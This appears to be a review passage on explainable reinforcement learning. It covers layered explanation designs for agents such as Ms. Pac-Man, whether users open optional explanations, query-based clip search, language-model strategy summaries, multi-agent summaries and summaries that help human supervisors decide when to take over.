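Participants who saw saliency maps in the 2021 videos saw them throughout, whether or not they had a question about the moment on screen. Huber and colleagues propose an interactive design instead. The viewer would first watch the strategy summary without highlighting, and could then ask what the agent was paying attention to. Text beside the saliency map would explain how to interpret it, and a virtual character might present that text. No known study has tested the complete design.

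### The reasoning step by step

The proposal rests on six claims, and researchers have tested only some of them with users:

| Claim | Evidence from users |
|---|---|
| A summary of important moments shows viewers what the agent is trying to do. | Supported by the 2021 experiment, especially in object selection. |
| A saliency map adds something the summary lacks. | Inconclusive in the 2021 experiment. |
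| Maps that run throughout a video overload viewers. | Suggested by participants' comments, but nobody has compared moving maps with still ones. |
| Hiding the maps until someone asks reduces the overload and keeps the benefit. | No test with reinforcement learning agents. |
| Users will ask, and will do so at moments when a map helps. | No test with these agents, and mixed results from other systems. |
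| Text prevents people from misreading the map. | No test in this design. |

Huber and colleagues acknowledge that showing maps less often does not make them easier to interpret, which is why they want to add text. But text can't supply what the map leaves out, such as whether a bright ghost is prey or a threat, unless the system has some other source of information. Text also can't help if two agents' maps look the same.

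The on-demand design needs fewer maps, an advantage Huber and colleagues do not mention. A 2021 summary needed maps for 105 decisions, while a viewer who stops at one moment needs only one map. The system could therefore use a slower method that responds better to the chosen action, and show the map on a still frame without blending it into the next one.

### An illustrative design for Ms. Pac-Man

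The design below is an illustration that nobody has built or tested. It assumes an agent trained with reward decomposition, because the third layer requires it.

| | Layer 1: What is it trying to do? | Layer 2: What did it use here? | Layer 3: What did it expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with a note on how often each kind of situation occurs | A still frame with a SARFA map and a sentence on how to read it | Reward bars for the chosen move and the next-best move |
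| Question it can answer | What does the agent do when its choice matters most? | Which objects affected this choice? | Which expected rewards favoured this move over the other? |
| Likely misreading | "It spends the whole game hunting ghosts." | "The ghost is bright, so the agent is chasing it." | "It will collect exactly these points." |
| Test | Describe the agent's goal and predict its moves in new situations | Say which object's removal would change the move | Say which reward the agent would give up in a new situation |

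In the earlier example, a junction has a power pill and several ghosts on the left and a long row of pills on the right. The clip shows Ms. Pac-Man going left. A viewer who wonders why she ignored the pills opens the second layer, which marks the power pill and the ghosts. This suggests they affected her choice, but she could be going for the power pill's own 50 points. The third layer shows an expected 18 points from blue ghosts on the left and 2 on the right, so the ghosts are the main reason to go left.

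For the second layer, the researchers could remove each object from the game and check whether the agent still went left. The correct answer would then come from the agent's behaviour, not the map being tested. For the third layer, they could put the agent at new junctions and record what it gave up. In both tests, all participants should see the summary, but only a randomly chosen half should have access to the extra layer.

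### Whether users would open the second layer

People may never ask for the saliency map. In their study of counterfactual images, Huber and colleagues had to exclude participants who never moved the slider that revealed the images. The best evidence on this problem comes from a tutoring system that teaches students an algorithm. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) studied students who received hints from the system and could read up to six pages about why and how it had chosen each hint.

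In the control group, students had to click a button to see the first page. Only 7 of 16 did so, and 3 of those 7 went on to another page. In the other group, the first page opened automatically, and a message encouraged students to keep reading if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. Of these 20 students, 14 went past the first page. This group also learned more than the control group. The groups differed in both the automatic opening and the message, so the study can't show which one made the difference.

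Bahel and colleagues deliberately recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thinking, so other people might open explanations more often. Opening explanations also did not guarantee learning. Two of the three control students who went past the first page spent an exceptionally long time on the later pages and learned very little.

In an earlier study of the same tutoring system, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), students also opened pages further down the menus less often. The Ms. Pac-Man design could have the same problem, because the reward bars would be in the deepest layer even though they have better support from user studies than the maps. If few people are likely to go beyond one extra layer, it might be better to offer the bars first.

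People's stated preferences may not predict which explanations they open. In *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022), 92 people considered explanations for a mobile health app and tended to say they would spend more time with ones they could question or interact with. But in the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), even when explanations were on the screen, participants often did not read them in detail.

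The system could instead decide when to show an explanation. *Less or More* (2025) tested this with recommendations on very small devices. People were no more satisfied with the recommendations when explanations appeared adaptively than when there were none, and they were less satisfied than when similar explanations always appeared. The adaptive explanations helped people understand the recommendations but made them slower to choose.

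Low use would also make a map's benefit hard to detect in an experiment. Suppose a map improves scores by half a standard deviation for people who open it and does nothing for everyone else. If 7 in 16 people open it, the average gain is only 0.22 standard deviations. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the experiment would need about 260 people per group, compared with about 50 if everyone opened the map. Analysing only those who opened it would not solve the problem, because they might be more motivated or more confused than the others.

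### Finding the moment that needs explaining

A viewer who is willing to ask for a saliency map may still not know which moments to ask about. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picks moments when the agent's decision is important, which may not be the ones a person misunderstands. One possible solution is to pause each clip before the important decision, ask the viewer to predict the agent's move, and offer the map if the prediction is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* raises the related question of whether people would look more closely when an AI's suggestion goes against their first instinct.

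The summary may not include the situation that puzzles a user. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recordings of the agent's play for the situations they want to see. In the version for the highway simulation, users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The menus allow 30,000 different queries.

The system describes every recorded state with simple facts, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and turns the query into a formula in temporal logic, which expresses the order of events. If a condition must hold until the agent reaches the end state, the formula is:

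$$(\varphi_s \wedge \varphi_c) \wedge X(\varphi_c \, U \, \varphi_e)$$

Here $\varphi_s$ describes the start, $\varphi_c$ the condition and $\varphi_e$ the end. $X$ means "from the next state" and $U$ means "until". The system reads the recording forwards until it reaches the end of a match, then backwards to find where the match began. In Ms. Pac-Man, a user could ask for clips that start with a ghost near a power pill, after which Ms. Pac-Man stays beside the pill until the ghost turns blue.

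Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could use these queries. They recruited 40 people, gave them about ten minutes of instruction, and analysed the answers of 38. Participants matched queries with clips or written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from misunderstanding the condition or mixing up which car was behind the other.

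A second study compared ASQ-IT with 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The 13 participants were graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They had to find out what made a car suddenly start trying to hit other cars. The trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Participants proposed explanations after watching two example clips, then used their assigned system to check them:

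| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 5 |
| Average score before checking (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking (out of 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

With so few people, a difference at least as large as 4 of 8 against 1 of 5 would occur by chance more than half the time. The before and after scores are also not quite comparable, because participants could at first get two points for including the right trigger among several ideas, but had to choose one at the end.

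The interviews were more informative than the scores. Four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group had the right trigger among their first ideas, but three of them rejected it in favour of a vaguer answer. They couldn't ask for clips that would have tested it. The ASQ-IT users could search for clips with the suspected trigger, then for similar situations without it. One of them had expected the agent to try to carry out the query, and perhaps fail, and had to learn that a query only finds recorded behaviour.

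Amitai and colleagues imagine users starting with HIGHLIGHTS and moving on to ASQ-IT when they want more detail, but did not test this. They caution that queries could be an unnecessary burden for someone who wants only a general impression, and that online crowdworkers have an incentive to finish quickly instead of exploring. Queries return further clips of behaviour, so a user would still need another layer to learn what influenced a decision.

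### Summaries in words

The first layer could also include a written description of the agent's strategy. Admoni and colleagues produce such descriptions by recording 50 games, using a program to turn each observation and action into a sentence, and asking GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to describe the patterns. They generate ten summaries, measure how similar these are in meaning, and choose one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

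Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points on average. The students agreed with 82% of the generated points, counting partial agreement as half. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls.

The user study had 192 participants and used agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. After watching two minutes of an agent's play, participants compared a written summary with a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, and 75.5% preferred the text. They then matched a summary to one of three agents. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any agent, but with one agent, people who read the text were more confident.

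Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent behaved as it did. But the language model received only descriptions of the agent's observations and actions and its running reward, not access to its network, so any reason in the text was inferred from behaviour. In a layered design, readers might accept such a reason and never open the map or the reward bars that could contradict it. Admoni and colleagues suggest showing a clip for each pattern in the text, which would at least let readers check that the pattern occurs. They also suggest letting users ask questions, but tested neither idea.

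### Summaries and questions for teams of agents

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) introduces a summary and a second layer of explanation for teams in which each agent acts on what it can see. The summary is a Hasse diagram, a chart showing which tasks come before others and which agents perform them. For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, the diagram has 8 boxes on average, compared with 534 for an older method that charts each agent separately.

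The second layer consists of answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. For example, an answer might be that two robots can complete a task only after another task is finished, and that a third task may also have to come first. "May" means that the recordings don't establish the order. The answers come from comparing recorded games, so they describe conditions under which the team completed a task, not what any robot's network based its decisions on.

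Boggess and colleagues tested the layers in separate studies. In the first, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older method. In the second, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour better with the new answers than with older ones, for all three types of question. The researchers supplied both the questions and the answers, so the second study does not show whether people would have asked those questions themselves. Neither study compared summaries alone with summaries plus answers, so how much the second layer adds is unknown.

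### Attention over a whole training run

A saliency map normally belongs in the second layer because it explains one decision. The relevance totals in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combine many such maps into a global description that could go in the first. In slightly simpler notation, the total for object $o$ is:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

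$X$ is the set of states and $P_o$ the pixels that belong to the object. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the last hidden layer, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ in that neuron's own map. The sum includes only the neurons in $S$, which together account for at least 90% of the relevance.

Besides the game-playing agents, Beylier and colleagues tracked these totals while training a simulated arm to press the button matching a colour on a display. The arm relied more on sensing its own position than on vision, perhaps because it could learn where the buttons were. When the researchers moved the buttons around during training, agents paid significantly more attention to seeing them (p = 0.009).

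A viewer could take in a chart of these totals much faster than 105 changing maps, but an average can hide what matters in a particular situation. Suppose ghosts are close in one state in ten, and receive 90% of an agent's relevance in those states and 10% in the others. Their average would be 18%. The method also requires states in which every chosen object is visible and none overlap, which would exclude the moment when Ms. Pac-Man touches a ghost. Beylier and colleagues did not test the totals with users.

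### When there is no time to ask

All these layers assume that the user can stop and think. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) consider a person who supervises an agent and can take control at any moment, such as the driver of a self-driving car. They argue that explaining each state in real time and expecting an immediate decision may not be feasible. They propose showing a summary before the agent starts, so that the supervisor already knows where the agent is likely to need help.

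One way to choose a summary is to train a simple model on its clips and test how well that model predicts the agent's actions in other situations. In a study of this method, 160 people saw a summary that scored either high or low on this test. The agent drove well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the leftmost one. People who had seen a high-scoring summary were better at recognising when they should take over than people who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

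Menkes and colleagues did not test whether a local explanation would be too slow, because the study had no group with local explanations and participants compared two paused scenes instead of supervising a moving car. A supervisor could still use saliency maps or reward bars before a drive to learn about the agent's weaknesses, or afterwards to investigate a mistake.
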